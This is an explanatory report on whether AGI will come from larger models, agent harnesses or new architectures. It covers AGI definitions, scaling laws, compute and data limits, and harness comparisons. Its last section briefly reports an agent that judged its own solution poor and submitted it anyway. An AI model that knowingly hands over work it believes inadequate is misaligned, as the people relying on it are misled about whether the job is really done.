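# Whether AGI Will Come from Larger Models, Better Agents and New Architectures Combined, or from a Single Breakthrough

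## What does it mean to say that AGI will come from a combination of advances?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a small group of researchers held on to this goal through the 1990s, when most of their field thought it disreputable. Many of the largest AI companies now expect to reach AGI within a decade, but they disagree about how. Some of their researchers expect it to come from scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models without changing the basic method. Others think present models mostly need the right software around them to become agents, which can act in repeated steps and use tools until they reach a goal. Still others want a new architecture, meaning a different network design or a different way for the network to learn.

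The synthesis view is that AGI will need larger models, better agents and new architectures together. Judging this view requires some agreement on what AGI is. The lack of agreement became very public in September 2026, when the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said he believed AGI had arrived, and the foundation behind a well-known test of progress towards AGI declined to say so.

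### Three definitions and one model

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To qualify, a system has to be good at most kinds of paid work and do that work without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers instead to systems "generally smarter than humans", a description that omits both conditions and is much harder to test.

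ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle-like tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", so the amount of practice matters. A model that had learned the written procedures of every profession might satisfy the charter but not ARC Prize's definition if it needed a thousand attempts at an unfamiliar game that a person picks up in ten.

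Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). By this definition, a system that lacks any one of those abilities is not AGI, however strong it is in the others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) turns a similar idea into a checklist, using a theory from intelligence testing that divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by Hassabis's own researchers, sets a lower bar, defining AGI as performance at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

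OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that users could decide for themselves (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said outright that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The AI researcher Gary Marcus listed ten tasks, of which he said a system should manage at least eight, and estimated that Astra could do one or two (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6*).

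OpenAI's own figures make the claim look weak against the charter's wording. The company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a workflow of many steps, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Astra led the models in OpenAI's comparison on both. The post gives no human scores for either test, so the figures do not prove that people do better, but they give little support for saying that a system outperforms people at most paid work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials contain no formal AGI claim.

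ARC Prize had more reason than most to side with Brockman, because Astra had just solved nearly all of its ARC-AGI-3 test of unfamiliar games (in one of two set-ups), usually in fewer moves than the median person. The foundation called this a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the world outside them often has neither. This follows from the word "any" in its definition, since efficient learning in one kind of closed game is evidence of the ability ARC Prize cares about but leaves most skills untested.

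The answer is more clearly no under Hassabis's definition. In April 2026 he listed continual learning (learning lastingly from experience after the main training has ended), memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Astra, which came out after he made that list, can keep notes during long jobs and search its own earlier work. This partly addresses the memory problem, but consulting notes is not by itself continual learning in Hassabis's sense.

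A fourth view is that AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that it was already here, because the language models of that time could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. They based this on the models' generality and set aside their level of skill.

Forecasts also differ by decades depending on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates are now out of date, since prediction markets centre on the 2030s, but the 69-year gap came from one group of respondents answering two similar-sounding questions. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar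 training and the same data still disagree once the definition is fixed. Much of that remaining disagreement is about the route to AGI.

### How a current system is built

Genewein and colleagues describe the present recipe, which begins with pretraining. Engineers run a vast body of human writing through a transformer, a neural network in which each word of a passage can draw on every earlier word. At each position the network gives a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave the right word a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Keeping the average penalty low requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world.

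Engineers next fine-tune the model, first on examples of instructions followed well and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a program or another model can score, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Fine-tuning used to take little computing compared with pretraining, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these stages have begun to match and overtake it. The engineers then freeze the weights, so the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software stores it.

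After training, a model can still perform better if it uses more computation per question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering or by producing several attempts and choosing among them. Researchers call this test-time compute, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

The last of these is the harness, the software around the model. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies, sometimes asking to run a search or a piece of code. The harness does so, adds the result to the record and sends the record back. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit. Long jobs produce more text than the model can read at once, so something has to decide what to keep. ARC Prize's two results for Astra, which came from the same weights, show how much depends on that decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI's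 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* sensibly concludes that the higher score belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model.

This recipe uses scale in pretraining, in reinforcement learning and each time the model answers. Work on agents contributes the harness, but it also shapes the earlier training, because companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to work in many steps with tools. The architectural choices are to use a transformer and to freeze its weights.

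Reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning fit none of these headings neatly. Reinforcement learning is a way of learning, so under the broad meaning of "architecture" its application to language models was an architectural advance. It also uses enormous amounts of compute and makes models useful as agents. Genewein and colleagues count test-time compute as part of scaling in their case for scale, but a few pages later they treat it as an evolution of the algorithms that raises ability partly independently of a model's size. Both descriptions are fair, so whether a forecaster sees the last few years as a success for scaling or as proof that scaling needed help depends on whether they classify reasoning models as scale or as a new method.

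Astra is no easier to classify. OpenAI credits it to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as people intend). The company updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, at the same time. It told reporters that Astra was its largest training run, using more than 100,000 GPUs (specialised processors). It has not said how much each of these contributed to the gain.

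### Four claims about the route

The scaling claim is that this recipe will reach AGI with more compute and data, without a fundamental change. Its defenders note that a model's error has fallen along approximate power laws as compute, data and size have grown. Genewein and colleagues add a theoretical argument, which they call incomplete. Mathematicians can describe an ideal general agent as a perfect predictor joined to a planner, and training a huge network to predict text looks like a crude, practical version of the predictor. Genewein and colleagues also observe that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly.

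The agent claim is that present models are nearly sufficient for AGI and that the shortfall lies in their surroundings, such as memory, tools and other agents to share the work. Agüera y Arcas supports this view by telling Musser that language is a gateway skill, because a model that has it can call on other programs for whatever it does badly. Brockman combines the agent claim with scaling and rules out the need for a new architecture. In April 2026, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI" and promised much better ones within the year. Meanwhile, OpenAI was dropping video generation to concentrate on a single application for coding, browsing and operating a computer.

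François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, was a blunt advocate of the view that AGI depends on one missing discovery. He argued on a podcast in 2024 that language models were a dead end for AGI and that the money spent on them had set the field back by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. That claim looks too strong now that Astra has nearly passed a test from Chollet's own foundation, whose write-up, which he reviewed, credits the model with meaningful progress towards generalisation. A version of the single-discovery view based on efficiency holds up better. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than people, would have read far less and would learn much better. If Bach is right, the missing discovery is a way of learning, and whoever finds it may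 need neither a larger model nor an elaborate harness.

The claim is that AGI requires several advances together. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe is insufficient for AGI, and say researchers are trying to add far longer memory, continual learning, and dependable decisions in interactive settings. They call these additions evolutions of the current paradigm because large teams are already pursuing them with full-sized models, and they think some of them will be necessary for AGI. They reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures, which they consider almost impossible to forecast. The word "consensus" deserves some caution, because nearly all of them work at Google DeepMind, whose head, Hassabis, has a similar view (he has spoken of one or two more breakthroughs), while the president of their main rival clearly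 disagrees.

### The weak claim and the strong one

Much of the agreement that AGI will come from a combination of advances is agreement only on the weak synthesis claim, which is that capability rises with any improvement in scale, agent software, or architecture and learning method. Hardly anyone denies this. Companies that bet on scale also build agent software and refine their networks, and a new learning method would still run better on more chips.

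The strong claim has two parts, necessity and balance. Necessity means that holding any single input at today's level keeps *C* below *T*, the level of capability that counts as AGI, however far the other two advance with the money, chips and data available in the period under discussion. The limit on resources matters because even very wasteful methods can work with unlimited compute. Balance means that no single input supplies most of the remaining gain. Each input could be necessary even if one of them supplied nearly all the gain, in the way that a car needs a key as well as an engine.

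The claim that every advance is necessary would be false if a system reached AGI without further progress in one of them. ARC Prize's standard test set-up is a small-scale way to check this for agents. It gives every model the same minimal harness, and the foundation expects a future AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 under those conditions. If larger models with an equally minimal harness matched the best assembled systems across a wide range of real work, better agent software would be helpful but not necessary. New architectures face a similar test in continual learning. If a model with fixed weights, using good notes and search, could take up a new job and improve at it over months as a person does, weights that change with experience would not be necessary. The claim that the advances contribute in balance would be false if a new training method, using existing compute and harnesses, produced a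 jump worth many years of earlier progress.

These observations only count as evidence if people define the terms beforehand. Any system that reaches AGI will have had a large training run, some kind of harness and a few changes to its network, so a defender of the strong claim could always say afterwards that all three contributed. The definition of AGI matters just as much. OpenAI attributed Astra to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and named no new architecture. If Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, then it did not require all three advances, unless today's reinforcement learning counts as a new architecture. Anyone who holds the strong claim must therefore argue that Astra is not AGI, and should state which definition they are using.

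## How far can larger models go by themselves?

The scaling claim is the easiest to quantify of the four claims about the route to AGI. When researchers train one kind of network at many sizes, its error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, so they can estimate the error of a very expensive model from a series of cheap ones. It is much harder to work out what the curve implies about AGI, or how long anyone can afford to keep training larger models.

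### What ten times more compute buys

In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) the basic scaling law has this form:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* / *F*^α

Here *F* is training compute in FLOP, and *L* is the model's average penalty on new text, the −log *p* described earlier. The floor *L*∞ is the penalty that would remain with unlimited compute, because even an ideal model can't predict every next word with certainty. *A* sets the size of the gap above the floor, and the exponent α sets how quickly the gap closes as compute grows. The law is fitted to experiments, and its slope can differ between ranges of model size, so extrapolating far past the data is risky.

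To work an example, it helps to split the gap in two, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) did in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. One part comes from the model being too small and the other from it having read too little. Their published constants contained an error, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected in *Chinchilla Scaling*:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658

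*N* is the number of parameters (the network's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, so *L* is about 1.974. Ten times as much compute allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, or 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms then fall to 0.055 and 0.049, and *L* to 1.921.

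The total penalty has dropped by less than 3%, while the gap above the floor has shrunk by a third. Another tenfold increase would remove about a third of the remaining gap. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%, but these probabilities multiply along a passage. Over a thousand tokens, the larger model would typically give the real text a probability about 10^23 times higher than the smaller one would.

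The original laws, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020), were fitted without a floor. Their penalty falls as *F*^−0.050, so ten times more compute lowers it by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times more compute. Because the exponents are so small, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the laws' influence to their regularity over many orders of magnitude, which made large models predictable. The exponents are small partly because the floor was left out. Experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) show that this omission makes the fitted exponents far too low and the fits much worse.

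### Two recipes for spending it

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

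Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training more than 400 models. They looked for the model size that gave the lowest error at each of nine fixed amounts of computation, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the training steps smaller towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run and took the results for shorter runs from partway through, before the small final steps. This made short runs look worse than they were and skewed the comparison between size and data. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small.

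DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model across a wide range of tests. By the corrected formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's error with about half the compute. That reduction required no new chips or architecture, so some of the gains from scaling depend on knowing how to balance model size and training data.

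Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter held up better than the constants Hoffmann's team published. Besiroglu's team showed that the software fitting one of Hoffmann's three estimates had stopped too early, which produced error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The faulty fit implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit gives about 20.

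That ratio is now mostly out of use. It minimises the training error for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but a company with many users also pays for every answer. Many developers therefore train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio calls for, which makes training less efficient but the model cheaper to use.

### Why lower error does not reveal which abilities appear

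The penalty is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and a model's penalty on those tokens drops from 4 to zero as it masters that reasoning. The average falls by 0.00004, less than a thousandth of the drop from the tenfold increase in the example above. A curve of the average could therefore stay smooth whether or not the model learned the skill.

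An agent that must get 50 independent steps right, and succeeds at each one 90% of the time, will finish about one job in 200. At 99% per step, it will finish about six in ten. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that at least some apparent leaps in ability result from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a measure with partial credit would show gradual improvement. This makes sudden "emergent" abilities less mysterious but not much easier to forecast, because a person who hands over a job usually needs all of it done.

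Some evidence suggests that the gains are broad. Kaplan's team tested their models on kinds of text that were not in the training data. The models did worse on this text by a roughly constant amount, so their performance on it improved in step with their performance on familiar text. The curve does not measure other abilities, such as continual learning.

### The argument for carrying on

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) uses the history of AI to make the best-known argument for relying on more compute. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat attempts to build in human understanding of the game in 1997. Search and self-play did the same in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed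 ones. Sutton argues that researchers build in human knowledge because they plan as though their computing power were fixed. This brings quick gains, but it complicates the method and makes it worse at using the much larger amount of compute that soon becomes available.

Sutton's argument is about which methods to prefer, and it does not guarantee that any particular method will reach AGI. He names search and learning as the methods that keep improving with compute, and he wants agents that can discover as people do, without our discoveries built in. Language models only partly fit this description, because they learn at enormous scale but from a record of what people have already discovered.

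Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar conviction from experiments. He guided the Kaplan project while at OpenAI, where the team saw no departure from the trend at the largest sizes they tried and expected bigger models to keep improving, though they accepted that the curve must flatten eventually. Amodei later said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", as Fortune (2025) reported. With a few weeks of the year left, whether he was right depends on the disputed definition of AGI. The strongest argument for his position is that the trend had already held over several orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws, compute trends and investment among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. But the trend is in prediction error, and going from lower error to AGI is a different kind of extrapolation.

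Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying these gains gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. They regard the estimate as conservative, though each factor is uncertain and the uncertainties compound.

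Strictly speaking, only hardware and spending count as scale. Together they multiply compute by 3.75 each year, close to the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs over the past decade. Four years of this would provide about 200 times more compute, and by the corrected formula the gap above the floor would shrink to about 39% of its present size. Adding four years of better algorithms would shrink it to about 19%. Sutton's argument rested on the falling price of computation, which now contributes less growth than either larger budgets or better algorithms.

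### Chips, money, power and text

The supply of chips is already growing more slowly than the largest training runs have. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running series from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That figure includes better hardware and higher spending, so it compares directly with Genewein's 3.75. If the largest run kept growing fourfold a year while new supply grew by a factor of 2.5, its share of that supply would rise by a factor of 1.6 every year and about tenfold in five years, which no single run could sustain for long. With 2.5 in place of 3.75, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 7.5 a year, which is still very fast.

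The supply of computing power may still grow faster. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI processors, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026 and reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s (an Nvidia processor used as a common unit). However, as models grow, chips can spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so doubling the number of chips can yield much less than double the useful work.

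If hardware spending keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a developer that spends $1 billion today will spend almost $100 billion five years from now. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether AI will earn enough to pay for this. If spending stopped growing, improvements in hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, so progress at the frontier would slow considerably but not stop.

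Power demand grows with the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 2 million of them would need about 1.4 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Broadcom's chips for the quarter would need less, because newer processors do the same work with less power, but they are only three months of shipments from one supplier.

The supply of good text is probably the tightest limit on pretraining. By Hoffmann's estimates, a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 26 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 290 trillion. The large filtered collections that Genewein and colleagues describe reach about three trillion, and they cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. Developers can use the same text more than once, and Chinchilla's training already included more than three passes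 through its copy of Wikipedia. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the scaling laws to repeated data. As training repeats the same text, the model's error approaches a limit set by the model's size and the amount of distinct text, and further compute then reduces the error very little.

Models can also write their own training text. Repeating this naively makes models plateau or even degenerate, but Genewein and colleagues think a model could produce better material by spending extra compute on each example or by acting in simulated environments. If that works, developers could make up for a shortage of text by using more compute.

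### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers have moved much of their spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which lets a model think longer before it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares the gains from these two uses of compute, using results that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute raised the score from roughly 26% to 88%. Ord finds that about 100 times more test-time compute typically brings the same gain. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score only about half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute.

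Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from a low base. Suppose reinforcement learning initially used 1% as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase would raise the total by 9%. A second would make the two equal and nearly double the total, and a third would multiply it by 5.5. Reinforcement learning now uses about as much compute as pretraining, so scaling it further adds much more to the total. Ord concludes that most further gains from this method will have to come from longer reasoning, which uses more compute every time the model runs.

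Ord raises the same worry about agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a person would take. That length has grown exponentially for years, but Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the charts omit what the work costs. If the cost per hour of work were also rising, the growth in task length would be a poor guide to what people could afford to automate.

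Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested this claim and found that the cost of the AI's work relative to a person's had not risen from one frontier model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks agents could complete still doubled about every three months. This is the best evidence against Ord on agents because it measures the disputed quantity directly. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning gives good returns, since the improvement could have come from elsewhere in training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning is thin. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in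 a little over three years.

Expensive runs have produced impressive results in 2026. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Heavy test-time spending is therefore not a dead end, though Ord's argument could be read that way. But these successes are concentrated in mathematics and software, where a program can check much of the work. Reinforcement learning also depends on a reliable score. Genewein and colleagues regard a scalable way of scoring general intelligence as an unsolved problem, so the returns to this kind of scaling could be much lower in work that can't be graded automatically.

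The largest training run does not produce the best model in every area. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest model, leads Epoch AI's overall capability index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering, however, it scores 164 to Fable's 167. OpenAI has not published how much compute separates these models, so the scores can't show how much capability a given increase in compute adds.

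### The researchers who doubted it

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey (AAAI, 2025) that critics of scaling still cite. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. TechSpot reported this as a judgment about adding computing power and data to current models, but the survey's wording is broader, because "current AI approaches" could also cover reinforcement learning, tools and reasoning at test time.

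The 475 respondents were mostly academics. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research laboratory, and roughly a fifth were students. More than half were in North America. Respondents chose which themes to answer, so the AGI figure may rest on fewer than 475 people. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example, and AAAI warns of self-selection there. The survey is fair evidence of academic doubt in early 2025 but weak evidence of opinion inside the companies that train the largest models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was a prominent exception inside industry. He told reporters that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, according to Fortune.

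Since the survey, neural language models have proved open conjectures, with symbolic software, which manipulates explicit logical rules, mostly limited to checking the result. These proofs count against another of the survey's answers, in which nearly 62% of respondents thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at a human level.

The 76% figure is harder to judge. If "current approaches" meant pretraining alone, Genewein and colleagues agree with the majority, and the companies' move into reinforcement learning suggests that they did too. If it meant everything in use in early 2025, progress in 2026 has weakened the doubters' case, though only someone who thinks AGI has already arrived could say they were wrong. No company has tested this directly by keeping the methods of early 2025 fixed and adding only compute.

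## How much do agents add to the model inside them?

Scaling improves the model or lets it think for longer. Supporters of the agent claim expect much of what is still missing for AGI to come from the harness, which many researchers call a scaffold. In principle, the claim is easy to test by running one model in two harnesses and comparing the scores. Several teams did this in 2026, and their results range from no measurable difference to a gap of 80 percentage points. The results vary partly because a harness does several jobs, and each team changed different ones.

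### One turn of the loop

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It divides the harness into six parts: an interface for observations, a manager for the context (the text the model reads), a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and progress, and a layer that checks the work and enforces limits.

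At the start of each turn, the context manager combines the user's request, a description of the available tools, the record of earlier turns and any saved notes that seem relevant. The model's only information about the job is this text and what it learned in training. If the manager leaves out the notes from an hour ago, even a very good model will repeat an hour of work.

The model then replies with an action, such as a request to open a file or run the program's tests. The reply is only text, so the action interface turns it into a command and runs it, usually in a sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from doing damage outside it). The observation interface turns the result into text for the model. A test run can print thousands of lines, so a good interface might pass on only the failures.

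The store keeps the result for later turns, along with any notes and files the model wrote for itself. When the record grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness can delete the oldest entries or ask the model to summarize the record, which developers call compaction. The control loop then starts another turn or stops. A well-designed harness runs the tests itself before accepting the model's report of success.

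Checking matters more as jobs get longer, because small errors compound. If a model gets 98% of its steps right and the harness catches and repairs half of the mistakes, the agent finishes about 61% of 50-step jobs instead of 36%. On a one-step job, the same harness would raise the success rate by only one percentage point.

### What forgetting costs

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions the player took with how many people needed. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

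| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's summary compares the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but the two scores come from different effort settings. The gap is about 36 points at the highest effort and about 80 at low effort. When the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning, effort made little difference, and all six scores fell within about three points of one another. When it did not, Astra's score rose 45 points between low and maximum effort. The most likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning must work the game out again at each move, which takes a lot of thinking to do well.

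The harness with less memory also cost more to run. At maximum effort, the Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $17,000. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter.

In the bottom row of the table, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps, but this is a guess.

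OpenAI had found the same weakness in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

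OpenAI had an interest in a harness that suited its model, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness removed something that Astra had learned to rely on. Restoring it took only two settings. It seems more accurate to say that a poor harness lowered Astra's score by about 36 points at maximum effort than that a good one made it 57% more capable.

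The model mattered at least as much as the harness. The older model, Sol, scored 38.3% with its memory, while the newer Astra scored up to 62.7% without it. The scores come from different sets of games, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

### Five comparisons with the model held fixed

ARC Prize deliberately made its Standard harness minimal, and few people would choose it for real work. Other comparisons used harnesses that people do choose. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested preregistered hypotheses on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In February 2026, METR checked whether its own simple harnesses led it to underestimate the models whose task lengths it measures. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source harnesses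 on programming tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of many agents.

| Study | Design | Effect on score | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 3 harnesses, 5 models, 139 questions, 3 attempts each | Up to 28 points within one model | $0.23 to $1.20 per correct answer on harder questions, across all pairs of model and harness |
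| METR | Claude Code against a simple loop for Claude Opus 4.5; Codex against METR's Triframe for GPT-5 | No significant difference in the length of task completed | A token budget four times larger barely changed the result for Claude Code |
| Vats and Golev | 3 harnesses, 2 models, 50 terminal tasks | 0 to 8 points | Up to 40 times the tokens per solved task |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 harnesses, 3 open-weight models, 642 coding tasks | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points for the three models | Up to twice the tokens per solved task for one model |
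| Gundlach and colleagues | Specialist and general harnesses, 18 models, several benchmarks | Harnesses explained more variation than models, with cost held fixed | Up to about 100 times cheaper at equal accuracy |

The two largest effects come from the studies with the weakest baselines. Gundlach's team compared every specialist harness with HAL's general one, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search. They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and that a baseline without any tools would have made the alternatives look even better by a wide margin. Some of the specialist harnesses may also work well only on their own benchmark.

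Starace's baseline was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. ReAct had a web browser, while the two more structured harnesses both had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points combine the effects of the loop and the tools. One structured harness had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other wrote a plan before carrying it out. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 almost the same boost over ReAct, which suggests that the choice between them mattered little for that model. It mattered a great deal for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy on the easier questions fell to 23% when it wrote the plan first.

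The 28-point gap is also the largest of ten, and it excludes attempts that a software fault spoiled. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. On that count, the gaps on the harder questions ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Haiku. These are still large effects, but 28 points is an extreme that forecasters should not treat as typical.

The coding studies compared harnesses that all worked reasonably well. In Dan's study, the three models solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so a better harness had little room to help. Dan and colleagues attribute 2.7% of the variance in success to the model and 0.3% to the harness. Both shares are small because task difficulty accounts for 32% and most of the rest is random variation between runs, but the model's share is still nine times the harness's.

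METR's result is the most surprising, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each tuned a harness to their own models. In repeated resampling of the data, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop 50.7% of the time, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe, a harness in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action, in only 14.5% of samples. METR notes that both companies designed their products for a user who checks in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering more help, though no user was present. Opus in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

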